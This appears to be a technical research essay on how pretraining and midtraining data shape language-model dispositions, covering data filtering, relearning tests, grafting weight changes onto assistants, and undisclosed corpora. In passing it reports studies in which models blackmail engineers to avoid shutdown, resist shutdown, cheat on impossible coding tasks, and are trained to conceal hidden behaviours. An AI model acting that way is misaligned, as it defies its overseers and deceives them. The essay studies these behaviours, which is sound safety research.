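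Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly restored the circuit-breaking models' accuracy but did not change that of the filtered models. The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught the specialist answers, so the circuit-breaking models must have kept most of them. A branch that continued on filtered text has no added safeguard that could wear off, so unchanged accuracy after training on unrelated text would not prove that it had forgotten anything. Such a branch needs the direct test on the withheld subject.

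The relearning curve can rise for reasons other than recovered or newly learned facts. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with false information and mixed the rewrites into midtraining, hoping to make the filtered models harder to retrain, but this often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. A relearning test could control for this by adding a run on false documents of the same kind, since any rise in that run can't come from learning the right answers.

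Unfamiliarity with the test format could also lower a filtered model's score, even if the model had the relevant knowledge. To check this, they trained the baseline and one filtered model on about 36 million tokens of other multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them barely changed.

The test needs a reference model that has never read the subject, and a researcher who starts from a released model seldom has one. Without it, comparing the treated branch with the control branch can show only that the treated branch has lost something. A partial remedy is to retrain the treated branch on half of the facts and test it on the other half. If it recovers the untrained facts, that would suggest it had retained the knowledge, provided that those facts can't be inferred from the retraining documents.

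### Why dispositions are harder to test this way

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works durably for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small part of its corpus. They suspect it works less well for propensities such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which requires no particular knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on two 1.7-billion-parameter models by Maini and colleagues, one of which had been trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. After further training on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, the filtered model was on average only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. But it was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained several examples of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues warn that these models are small and the result may not apply to leading ones.

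This weakens the relearning test for researchers studying dispositions. If a few thousand examples can instil the behaviour in a model whose training data never described it, a fast rise in the behaviour is weak evidence of what the earlier training data contained. The effect of filtering may also be fragile, since Tice and colleagues' filtered model lost much of its advantage during post-training. Internal activations may give better evidence of whether a model has retained a disposition.

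### Putting the withheld text back

If adding text late works better than removing it late, a filtered model should catch up with an unfiltered one once it trains on the withheld documents. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using models that learn to fill in hidden amino acids from the rest of a protein, much as a text model learns to predict words. They trained the models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. Some trained on the full corpus and others on a version without viral proteins.

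Filtering increased the error on viral proteins but hardly affected the error on other proteins. The researchers then trained filtered models on 434,907 withheld viral sequences for 1.31 billion tokens, about 1/240 of the pretraining total. At every model size, the average scores for filling in viral sequences and for predicting the effects of mutations caught up with those of the unfiltered model. This was also true of the models with the widest filter, which had removed about 1.9 million similar non-viral sequences that the extra training did not include.

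The recovered model still matched the unfiltered one after another round of training. The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter filtered, recovered and unfiltered models on laboratory measurements of mutations, then tested them on new viral measurements. They compared the models by rank correlation, which is 1 when a model puts all the mutations in the right order. The recovered model scored within 0.001 of the unfiltered one, while the filtered model scored 0.063 below it.

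These results support late addition as a substitute for early exposure, but they don't show that the two produce indistinguishable models. Maiwald and colleagues count a model as recovered at the first checkpoint where it reaches the unfiltered model's score, which a steadily improving model will usually do at some point. A stricter test is whether one amount of extra training makes the model match the unfiltered one on every measure, and the results did not quite meet it. After the full 5,000 steps, scores on some individual mutation tests were still below the unfiltered model's, by up to 0.136, while most of the recovered models had overtaken the unfiltered ones at predicting which parts of a viral protein touch. Error on non-viral proteins rose slightly. Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences may reflect chance variation between runs.

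Overshooting on some measures fits what Tice and colleagues found with continued pretraining, where documents added late in training had more influence than the same kind of documents spread throughout. The protein models had a much simpler task, though, and were tested on ability, so their close match on average doesn't show that dispositions would match too.

Maiwald and colleagues did not test the reverse case, in which the unfiltered model would continue training on a corpus without viral proteins. Their closest experiment trained both models on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins only. The filtered model's rank correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, still 0.091 below the unfiltered model after the same training. Their figures imply that the unfiltered model also improved, from about 0.257 to 0.305. Training without viral examples therefore did not eliminate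 its advantage on viral proteins, and even helped it use what it had already learned. This was a short supervised run, and a long continuation at a higher learning rate could have a different result.

O'Brien and colleagues consider filtering strongly resistant to 305 million tokens of further training, while Maiwald and colleagues cite the same figure as the most that recovery takes and consider filtering easy to undo. Maiwald and colleagues retrained on the withheld viral sequences as a whole, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used about 24,000 papers, although their filter had flagged tens of millions of documents. A small retraining set is suitable for detecting retained knowledge, but testing whether late exposure can replace early exposure requires restoring much more of the filtered data.

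A researcher who wants to know what a subject contributes to a model can instead reverse the experiment, starting from a released filtered model and adding the subject. A control branch receives other text. The difference between the branches, with its sign reversed, estimates the effect of removing the subject, though adding the subject late in training still distorts the estimate in the usual ways. O'Brien and colleagues released filtered models that make this possible for the subject they filtered out, but for most other subjects, no filtered model of comparable size may be available.

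### Continuing on filtered text in Portuguese and Romanian

Some researchers continue pretraining on filtered and unfiltered text for a different purpose, to find out what makes good training data. In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) started from Llama 2 7B, which had been trained on little Portuguese. They trained one copy on 100 billion tokens of Portuguese web text, and another for two passes over about 10 billion tokens that a classifier had picked from the same corpus for educational or scientific content.

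On a benchmark of more than 40 Portuguese tasks, the released model scored 29.5. The unfiltered branch reached 34.6, and the filtered branch reached 37.6 with 20 billion training tokens, a fifth as many. (Elsewhere in the paper, the filtered score is 36.3, which is still higher than the unfiltered score.) When Almeida and colleagues limited the unfiltered branch to 20 billion tokens, it scored 32.9.

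A 1.1-billion-parameter model gave less clear results. The filtered branch scored 13.7, against 14.4 for 100 billion unfiltered tokens and 13.0 for 20 billion. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity to benefit from the better text. The ranking of the two datasets depended on which model the researchers continued training, as well as on the data.

Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, also continued pretraining from Llama 2 7B. They scored Romanian web documents for educational value and kept 6.43 billion tokens. For the same number of training tokens, the filtered text gave better results than the unfiltered text on Romanian translations of three standard benchmarks. It also beat a similarly sized selection made with another research group's filter. They used continued pretraining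 because the filtered corpus was too small to train a model of that size from scratch.

Both studies show which text is better to continue on, but not what a model pretrained from scratch on the filtered text would be like. Both branches in each study inherit everything that Llama 2 learned from its own, mostly English, corpus, including whatever the Portuguese or Romanian filter would have removed from it. A model that started from random weights would learn only from the filtered text, and could lack the variety that the released model already had.

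Whether further training can imitate a filter also depends on the filter's purpose. A quality filter makes room for more useful text, which the model learns from directly. Much of the benefit in these studies could come from that higher concentration of useful text, which is a form of addition. When the aim is to make a model ignorant of a subject or to weaken a disposition, the text that replaces the removed documents doesn't help achieve it.

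### A comparison that released checkpoints allow

None of these studies compares an unfiltered model trained further on filtered text with a model trained on filtered text from the start. The checkpoints from O'Brien and colleagues would allow this comparison, since they include the unfiltered model and its filtered counterparts after 500 billion tokens. Continuing the unfiltered checkpoint on blocklist-filtered midtraining data would produce the missing model, filtered only in midtraining. The finished baseline would be the control, and the model trained with the blocklist in both phases would be the from-scratch result to imitate. Continuing the filtered checkpoint on unfiltered midtraining data would test adding text on the same subject late in training.

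Each new run would take 50 billion tokens, an eleventh of a full run. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a full run takes about 15,600 H100-hours, so each new run would take around 1,400. The relearning test would then show whether the late-filtering model behaves more like the baseline or the model never trained on the subject.

This set-up would probably favour late filtering. O'Brien and colleagues chose a midtraining mix with a large share of scientific papers, partly so that the baseline would do well on the biology questions, and the baseline may have gained some of its knowledge during midtraining. Midtraining also rewarms the learning rate, which should speed up forgetting. If the late-filtering model still relearned the subject about as fast as the baseline, a shorter and gentler continuation of another released model would probably do no better.

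## Choosing between a larger released model and a smaller one trained from scratch

The from-scratch models in the comparisons above had at most 6.9 billion parameters. At that size, a research group can afford to train two models on corpora that differ in a known way, and can attribute a large difference between the models to the text. But many of the behaviours that worry AI developers, such as sabotaging a long task or blackmailing a colleague, require abilities that models of this size lack. A large released model may have those abilities, but the researcher didn't choose its training history and usually can't inspect it.

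Comparison with a control branch removes any effect of the released model's earlier training that is the same in both branches, but it can't be used to tell whether that training made the model more or less responsive to the new documents.

### What the same compute buys

The estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives an exchange rate between sizes. The six cancels, leaving

tokens for the large model = tokens for the small model × (small model's parameters ÷ large model's parameters)

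Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens takes as much compute as continuing to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 54 billion tokens (550 × 6.9/70). This assumes dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

Few studies of added documents need that many tokens. Tice and colleagues gave their late variants one billion tokens of continued pretraining and four billion of supervised post-training. If each 70-billion-parameter branch received the same amounts, a from-scratch pair with the same post-training would take as much compute as 21 branches. With that compute, a researcher could train ten treated and ten control branches, either to repeat the experiment with different seeds or to try several sets of documents.

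For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count toward training compute. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, so the compute used for the 6.9-billion-parameter run would be enough to continue training it for about 290 billion tokens.

Memory depends on the total number of parameters, however. Training all the weights with AdamW means storing four numbers per parameter: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes each, that comes to 110 gigabytes for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 1.1 terabytes for the dense 70-billion-parameter model and 4.5 terabytes for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s could finish the small from-scratch run in about 15 weeks but wouldn't have enough memory for the 70-billion-parameter run. Low-rank adapters reduce the memory needed by leaving the original weights fixed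 and training a pair of thin matrices beside each large one, so only the thin matrices need gradients and running averages.

Training from scratch can also take much less compute than in Tice and colleagues' design. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. By the same formula, one such run takes as much compute as continuing to train a dense 70-billion-parameter model on 2.4 billion tokens. At that scale, the main objection to training from scratch is the resulting model's limited capabilities.

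### What each design can measure

Tice and colleagues gave their models two-option questions because the models could not handle the long contexts, tool use and multi-step actions that more realistic tests require. They chose to train several weak models rather than fewer capable ones so that they could test more data interventions. Two-option questions measure which action a model picks, but not whether it would suggest that action unprompted or could carry it out.

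Some free-text tests also work on small models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* measured how often adversarial prompts drew out harmful answers across five benchmarks. When the researchers appended short moral reflections to 10 per cent of the documents from the start of pretraining, the average success rate was 1.7 per cent, 63 per cent lower than for the baseline. The baseline rate was therefore only about 4.6 per cent, and the absolute difference was under three points.

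In a larger model, the same intervention can look effective or useless depending on the test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. It trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, trained another on the same amount about misbehaving AIs, and gave the third none of these documents. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

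The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' two-option questions, but all three chose the aligned action far more often than in the original study, and the gaps between them were smaller. The models trained on good and bad examples scored similarly on five of seven chat tests. The model trained on good examples did better on a blackmail test, in which the model learns that a person is about to replace it, and the model trained on bad examples did better on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being. In the agentic tests, the model works through a task in several steps, and some of these tests used impossible coding problems to see whether it would cheat. The three models' averages on the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

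The same three models took every test, so model size can't explain why the documents affected one kind of test and not the others. The two-option questions describe situations close to those in the documents, and the effect faded as the tests became less similar to them. Tice and colleagues' models might have shown the same pattern if they had been able to take agentic tests. The two studies are harder to compare directly because OpenAI's model also had a different history, no replay and a different kind of post-training.

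OpenAI's untreated model received no extra tokens, so it is not a full control. Both treated models scored at least as well as the untreated one on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that training on stories about alignment failures may have made such failures more salient to the model, whichever way the stories ended. Training another branch on 340 million tokens of unrelated text would show whether the topic mattered.

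*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up earlier tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude, a large model, on documents based on a constitution (a written statement of how the model should behave), chat examples and varied environments. Anthropic reports that all three lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour in honeypots, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, including honeypots kept out of training. Outside researchers can't start from Claude's base model, but they can try constitutional documents on a large open one.

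### Constitutional documents in a 120-billion-parameter model

According to Nutter and colleagues, *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) started from NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron Super and trained one version on equal parts constitutional documents and generic pretraining text, and a control version on generic text alone. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning followed. Midtraining covered about one billion tokens and ran on 88 GH200 GPUs.

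Cho and colleagues found that the constitutional documents almost eliminated blackmail before supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with a rate of 0 per cent against 19 per cent for the control. Nutter and colleagues then tested the released checkpoints from those two later stages, taking 400 samples from each. After supervised fine-tuning, the midtrained model blackmailed in 31.5 per cent of samples and the control in 37 per cent. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 32.5 and 45 per cent.

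Each of these later differences has a sampling error of about 3.4 points, so the 5.5-point gap after supervised fine-tuning could be chance, but the 12.5-point gap after reinforcement learning probably isn't. Different groups measured the early and late rates, so part of the jump from 0 to 31.5 per cent could come from differences in testing. Even so, most of the protection had gone. The control's rate also more than doubled, which suggests that post-training made both versions more likely to blackmail and that the documents only partly offset this.

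Not all of the other effects lasted through reinforcement learning. On an alignment test from Tice and colleagues, the midtrained model scored 98.1 per cent afterwards and the control 94.1, about the same gap as before. The midtrained model did slightly worse than the control on two other measures. It stayed aligned under pressure to change its answer 86.9 per cent of the time, against 88.8 for the control, and scored 91.3 against 92.7 on conflicts between values. A researcher who used only the first test would have concluded that the benefit survived post-training.

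A pair of 6.9-billion-parameter models could not have produced the blackmail result. The result is a sound measurement of how one billion tokens late in training affected this model, because it was compared with a matched control.

### How grafting works

With grafting, the researcher doesn't have to repeat post-training for each set of documents. The four-step procedure requires a released base model and the assistant that the developer made from it.

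1. Take the base model's weights, θ_base, and the assistant's weights, θ_post.
2. Train the base model on the synthetic documents by ordinary next-token training, either adjusting all the weights or fitting a low-rank adapter.
3. Record the change in the weights, Δ.
4. Add Δ to the assistant's weights, to get θ_post + Δ.

The two models have the same architecture, so each entry in Δ has a counterpart in the assistant. Rearranging the sum shows why it might resemble a midtrained model:

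θ_post + Δ = (θ_base + Δ) + (θ_post − θ_base)

The first bracket is the midtrained base model, and the second is the change that post-training made to the original base. In a real pipeline, post-training would start from θ_base + Δ and might change the weights differently. Let P(x) be the change that post-training makes when it starts from weights x. The real result minus the graft is then P(θ_base + Δ) − P(θ_base). If post-training would have removed some of what the model learned from the documents, the graft does not include that loss.

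When the training mix includes replay, Δ also contains whatever the model learned from the replay text. Nutter and colleagues remove this in their *anchored* graft by training a second copy of the base model on replay alone and taking Δ as the difference between the two trained copies. This is the weight-space equivalent of subtracting a control branch, and it requires one more short training run.

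### How closely a graft matches midtraining

Nutter and colleagues tested the approximation by building the model it approximates, using Qwen3-14B. They trained one copy of the base model on 13.6 million tokens of documents about an AI with a hidden concern for animal welfare, plus an equal amount of educational web text, and trained a control on web text only. They then gave both models the same instruction tuning, on about 219 million tokens. They made an anchored graft on the control and, for comparison, trained another copy of the instruction-tuned control directly on the documents.

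Another language model scored the trained behaviour from 0 to 100 in answers to 200 prompts. Preference strength measures how firmly a model chooses between paired items, with 0 meaning random choice. The figures are averages over two training seeds where both were available.

| Measure | Control | Midtrained | Graft | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | 29 | 46 | 72 | 66 |
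| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 82 | 92 | 65 | 3 |
| Refusal of harmless requests, % | 5 | 7 | 32 | 47 |
| Preference strength | 18 | 16 | 14 | 11 |

The graft did much less damage than direct training, but it still lost 17 points in mathematics and refused far more harmless requests than the midtrained model. It was also more likely to treat as real invented people and companies that the documents never mentioned. Midtraining raised this tendency by only 5 points over the control, while the graft raised it about two-thirds as much as direct training did.

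On the behaviour itself, the graft matched the midtrained model less closely than direct training did. Midtraining raised the score by 17 points over the control, while the graft raised it by 44. A researcher who used the graft to estimate how strongly the documents would affect a finished assistant would have overestimated the effect by a factor of about two and a half.

The Nemotron checkpoints show the same problem at a larger scale. When Nutter and colleagues grafted the constitutional midtraining onto the control after supervised fine-tuning, the blackmail rate fell to 1.2 per cent, compared with 31.5 per cent for the model that was midtrained and then fine-tuned. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 0.2 and 32.5 per cent. They present grafting as a way to restore the benefit of midtraining, and it may be one for a developer who wants less blackmail. But the graft underestimates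 the full pipeline's blackmail rate by about 30 percentage points. They recommend using a graft to check the direction of an effect before adding documents to midtraining, which fits this evidence better than using it to estimate the size.

### Grafts on other large models

Nutter and colleagues used the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to test whether training on the documents has to come before post-training. They trained adapters on the midtrained base and on several post-trained checkpoints, then added each adapter to every checkpoint on the same branch. Only the adapter trained on the base model preserved the assistants' preferences. On the final instruction-following model, preference strength was 61 without an adapter, 63 with the base model's adapter, and between 32 and 44 with the adapters trained on post-trained checkpoints. One adapter trained on the base model can therefore be reused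 on later checkpoints.

The Olmo model also learned much less from the graft. When completing sentences about the companies and systems invented for the documents, the final instruction-following model assigned a 24 per cent probability to their being real before training, 48 per cent with the graft and 93 per cent after direct training. When it answered in its own words, it treated them as real in none of the judged answers with the graft and in 90 per cent after direct training. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, these last two figures were 10 and 100 per cent. In these models, grafting did not install a belief as strongly as direct training did, contrary to the paper's general claim.

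After grafting, Llama 3.3 70B accepted the invented entities but showed little of the hidden behaviours. Its average score across the four behaviours rose from 27 to 43 with grafting and to 75 with direct training. A second training stage, meant to teach the models to conceal the behaviours, nearly closed the gap, perhaps because some of its examples displayed the behaviours in chat form. Nutter and colleagues did not make midtrained versions of Llama or Olmo, so it's hard to say whether these grafts are too weak or direct training is too strong, as it was in Qwen3-14B.

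The largest test used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Belief in the invented entities rose from 13 per cent to 76 with the graft and 73 with direct training, and the behaviour score rose from 39 to 54 with the graft and 50 with direct training. The model's preference strength fell from 68 to 63 with the graft and to 57 with direct training. These effects were smaller than in most of the other models, and Nutter and colleagues suspect they had not tuned the training settings for a model of this size. They tested one behaviour with one training seed, so the result shows grafting is feasible at this scale but is only weak evidence of how reliable it is.

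Multiplying Δ by more than one can strengthen a weak graft. When the researchers trained on conversations containing bad medical or financial advice, the grafted models gave almost no misaligned answers to unrelated questions at ordinary strength, but 12 to 16 per cent of their answers were misaligned at two and a half to three times that strength. The researchers saw this pattern only with chat-format data. With documents about false facts, increasing the strength quickly broke the model.

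Grafting also lets a researcher try reinforcement learning on a model that can already reason. Baines and colleagues grafted their shipping charter onto Gemma-4-26B-A4B, then trained it on the assignments in which the charter and profit agree. The graft raised charter-following by 34 points over the control when this training used supervised examples, and by 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the more profitable ship. The comparison is not fully matched, because the control graft had trained on 50 million tokens and the charter graft on 190 million. The results are still a reason to run any planned reinforcement learning on top of a graft before predicting how a finished assistant will behave.

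### Which design suits which question

| What the researcher wants to know | Design |
|---|---|
| Whether removing text, or reading it early, changes a disposition | A small from-scratch pair |
| What late documents do to a model that reasons or uses tools | Treated and control branches of a large released model, each with its own post-training |
| Which of several document sets deserves a full test | Grafts on a large released model |
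| Whether text read throughout pretraining causes a behaviour that only large models can show | Both a small pair and large branches |

The small pair is worth training only if a model of that size can show the behaviour. One check that takes little compute is to fine-tune a released model of similar size and training length on examples of the behaviour and see whether it can pass the test. If it still fails, finding no difference between two from-scratch models would be uninformative. How much a model responds to documents can also depend on its size. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining did not change Gemma 3 4B's behaviour at any dose they tried, although it affected the larger models.

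Post-training for the large branches should include whatever stages the claim is about. If Cho and colleagues' experiment had stopped after midtraining, it would have supported a claim of near-total protection against blackmail, but that protection was lost in a later stage. A graft skips that stage, so it can't replace the actual post-training.

Running both designs makes sense when the claim is about pretraining as a whole and the behaviour needs a capable model. The two experiments should use the same documents and share at least one test suitable for the small models, as OpenAI's did with Tice and colleagues' questions. If the effects agree on that test, the large model's agentic results become better evidence of what early exposure would do, though they remain an extrapolation. If the effects disagree, the cause could be model size, training history, timing or post-training. Giving a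 small branch the same late treatment as the large model would take the least compute of the ways to begin separating these causes. A researcher who can run only the large branches should limit the conclusion to late training.

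## Choosing a base model when its training data are undisclosed

A model has *open weights* if anyone can download its parameters and train them further. It has *open data* if the developer has also published the training corpus, or enough to rebuild it. Many of the large models that researchers use for continued pretraining have open weights only.

A researcher can't tell from a general description of the corpus whether the model has already been trained on the kind of document they plan to add. According to the *Alibaba Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the technical report for Alibaba's Qwen3 models mentions 36 trillion tokens, 119 languages and dialects, and broad categories such as code, books and synthetic data. The centre still gave the company 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. Nobody outside Alibaba has the corpus D, so nobody else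 could train the from-scratch pair that defines W.

### What a control branch removes and what it leaves

Let h stand for the relevant text that a base model has already read, and measure the disposition in log-odds. The model starts at a level a(h). The extra training shifts it by c(h) even without the intervention, and the new documents shift it by a further d(h). Then

treated branch = a(h) + c(h) + d(h)

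control branch = a(h) + c(h)

M = d(h)

The starting level and the effect of the extra training cancel, but d(h) still depends on h. The effect of new documents can depend on what the model was trained on before. Statisticians call this dependence an *interaction*, and no control branch made from the same base can cancel it.

Suppose two base models, A and B, are the same size, but A was trained on no text about AIs that accept being shut down, while B was trained on 1.5 billion tokens of it. In both models, the log-odds of resisting shutdown after n billion tokens of such text are −2(1 − e^(−2n)), so each further token has less effect. The researcher then trains each model on 0.5 billion more tokens of this text, and the control text has no effect.

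| | Base A | Base B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant tokens already read | 0 | 1.5 billion |
| Resists shutdown, control branch | 50% | 13.0% |
| Resists shutdown, treated branch | 22% | 12.3% |
| M, in log-odds | −1.26 | −0.06 |

M, the measured effect of the documents, is twenty times larger in A than in B. A researcher who used only B would conclude that the documents hardly matter, even though B starts at 13 per cent because it was already trained on documents of the same kind. Measuring the effect in log-odds doesn't solve the problem, because B's earlier training has already produced most of the possible effect.

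Earlier training data may also strengthen the effect of new documents. In the continued-pretraining models of Tice and colleagues, documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the log-odds of the misaligned choice by 4.5 in the model first trained on the ordinary corpus, but by only 2.7 in the one first trained on the filtered corpus, which contained less text about AI. After post-training, without a system prompt, the reductions were 1.1 and 1.2, respectively. These single runs are weak evidence of an interaction, especially because log-odds magnify small differences between rates near zero.

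A post on the forum LessWrong, *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, provides a clearer case. The experimenters fine-tuned nine base models on 1,000 answers to everyday requests, written by another company's assistant, after removing those that mentioned an AI's identity. Human-written answers to the same requests served as the control. They then asked each model who it was. After training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, Olmo 3 32B claimed to be Claude 52.8 per cent of the time, against 2.8 per cent for the control. After training on GPT-4o's answers, every base model except Pythia, whose corpus predates ChatGPT, claimed to be GPT significantly more often than its control did. The effects were stronger in models whose training data ended later. However, they were also stronger in larger models, and each set-up had one training seed, so pretraining data may not explain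 all of the difference.

### What a hidden corpus may contain

**Text about AI.** The same experimenters searched Olmo 3's pretraining corpus and found 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT. An undisclosed corpus from around the same time probably contains a similar number. It may also contain the intervention, because Tice and colleagues published about 11 billion tokens of their synthetic documents along with their test questions. Any developer who has gathered web text since then could have collected both.

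Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics problems to several base models and checked whether each model answered the question or continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, without any formatting to mark the problem as a user's question. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and the researchers call it a nearly pure base model. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 per cent when given only the question, 23.8 per cent when four worked examples preceded it, and zero with one common chat format.

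Qwen2.5-Math's developers used question-and-answer pairs from chat data in pretraining, and Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that they trained the model on each question and answer as one continuous text. A model branched from such a base starts with some of an assistant's habits, so post-training may appear to preserve or create a disposition that was partly there already. Tu and colleagues find that more mainstream developers now include instruction data in midtraining, so the practice seems to be spreading.

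**Another assistant's identity.** The Olmo 3 32B base model identified itself as GPT in 25.6 per cent of answers, Claude in 4.0 per cent and DeepSeek in 4.0 per cent. Post-trained models also misidentify themselves. *who do llms self identify as*, another LessWrong post, covers 190 models, most of them post-trained. About 60 per cent gave a name other than their own at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1 per cent of its answers. Several versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 were more consistent, and when they gave a wrong name, it was nearly always Claude.

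If a model's answers identify it as another developer's assistant, that is weak evidence that it was trained on that assistant's outputs, although many people take it as a sign of this. Ordinary web text now contains many conversations with ChatGPT and Claude, and light fine-tuning can change the name a model gives. For a researcher choosing a base, such answers do show that the model already has a concept of an AI assistant. Training it on new documents about "AI assistants" will therefore modify a character it has already learned, possibly that of a particular product.

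The longest-running dispute over benchmark questions in undisclosed training data concerns Qwen. Researchers found that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, reports that Llama and Olmo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Anyone who tested only Qwen would have credited the training method with a gain that depended on the base model.

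In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had memorised benchmark problems by giving them the first 60 per cent of each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 questions word for word, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8 per cent. Neither model completed any from LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark. When the researchers trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved its performance. They conclude that MATH-500 had leaked into Qwen's training data and that random rewards mainly helped the model recall it.

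Others accept the leak but dispute how much it explains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) points to logic tasks on which Qwen2.5-7B did well with no sign of memorisation, and argues that strong ability alone can make a model respond to poor rewards. Another explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm amplifies Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in code. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. All of these explanations attribute the gain to something already present in the base model, so a researcher has reason to choose a base carefully whichever is right. The same caution applies to newer versions, since *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same contamination pattern in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

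The same thing could happen with a published test of dispositions. A researcher can use Wu and colleagues' check by giving the base model the first part of each scenario and counting how often it completes the rest word for word. A high rate would be a reason to write new scenarios. A low rate is less informative, since the model may have been trained on paraphrases of the scenarios.

Some developers now add a large midtraining stage after ordinary pretraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5 among the models that received hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and agentic data (records of a model using tools to work through tasks). A checkpoint released as a "base" after such a stage has already been trained extensively to act as an assistant.

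These mixes may also include text about who the assistant is. Two Qwen3.5 base models often called themselves Qwen, so the experimenters suspected that the pretraining mix contained identity data. If a developer had also added documents about good conduct, as in the constitutional midtraining of Nemotron, an outside researcher who trained the model on similar documents might see little further effect and wrongly conclude that such documents don't work.

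### What the model families disclose

The table shows what researchers can download for each model family. A dash marks an item to confirm in the model's repository before planning an experiment that depends on it.

| Family | Pretraining corpus | Order of the data | Intermediate checkpoints | Optimizer state | Midtraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | No such stage |
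| Olmo 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Olmo 3 | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| LLM360 Amber | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | No such stage |
| Marin | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Apertus | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| SmolLM3 | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Deep Ignorance | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Gemma 3 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen3 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Llama 3 | No | No | No | No | No |
| GLM-4.5 | No | No | No | No | No |

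Which training materials researchers need depends on the experiment. To search for text like the planned intervention, they need only the corpus and the midtraining mix. To rewrite a particular stretch of training, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with Olmo 2, they also need the order of the data, intermediate checkpoints and the optimizer state.

The models in the Deep Ignorance suite differ from one another in a known way, an advantage the larger open families lack. O'Brien and colleagues published both training mixes along with the models. But they stopped training once the models were good enough at biology for the experiments, and did not try to match the best models of that size.

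Some developers release part of the data. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) continued training NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super 120B base on 600 million tokens, half of which were pretraining text that the model had already seen. Replaying a model's own training text is impossible when the corpus is hidden. Baines and colleagues used text from Olmo 3's midtraining mix as replay for Gemma and GLM models, which may never have been trained on it. Such text may do less to preserve a model's existing knowledge.

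### Remedies and their limits

**The first step is to measure the disposition in the released base.** If the model already behaves as the documents recommend, another base will leave more room to detect an effect. The test should use several prompt formats, since one change of format took Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 38 per cent to zero. This measurement gives a(h) but not d(h). A base that chooses the aligned action half the time may have been trained on no text about the subject or on a great deal of conflicting text, and these two bases could respond differently to the same documents.

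**It helps to repeat the experiment on two unrelated model families.** Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air and Gemma 3 27B on 190 million tokens about their shipping charter, then fine-tuned them on examples that demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. On the other two rules, the charter documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM and from 26 to 37 per cent in Gemma. The shift in log-odds was about three times as large in GLM, but the models differ in size and design as well as in corpus, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these made the difference.

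The same benchmark can also contaminate unrelated model families. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores on the MATH benchmark of 45.9 per cent for Qwen3-4B, 51.2 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 26.3 for Gemma-2-2B, against 14.8 for a small Pythia model used as a baseline. Wu and colleagues had found little memorisation in another Llama model, so the result depends on the model and the test. Still, developers draw on much of the same web, so two families may agree because they were trained on the same documents.

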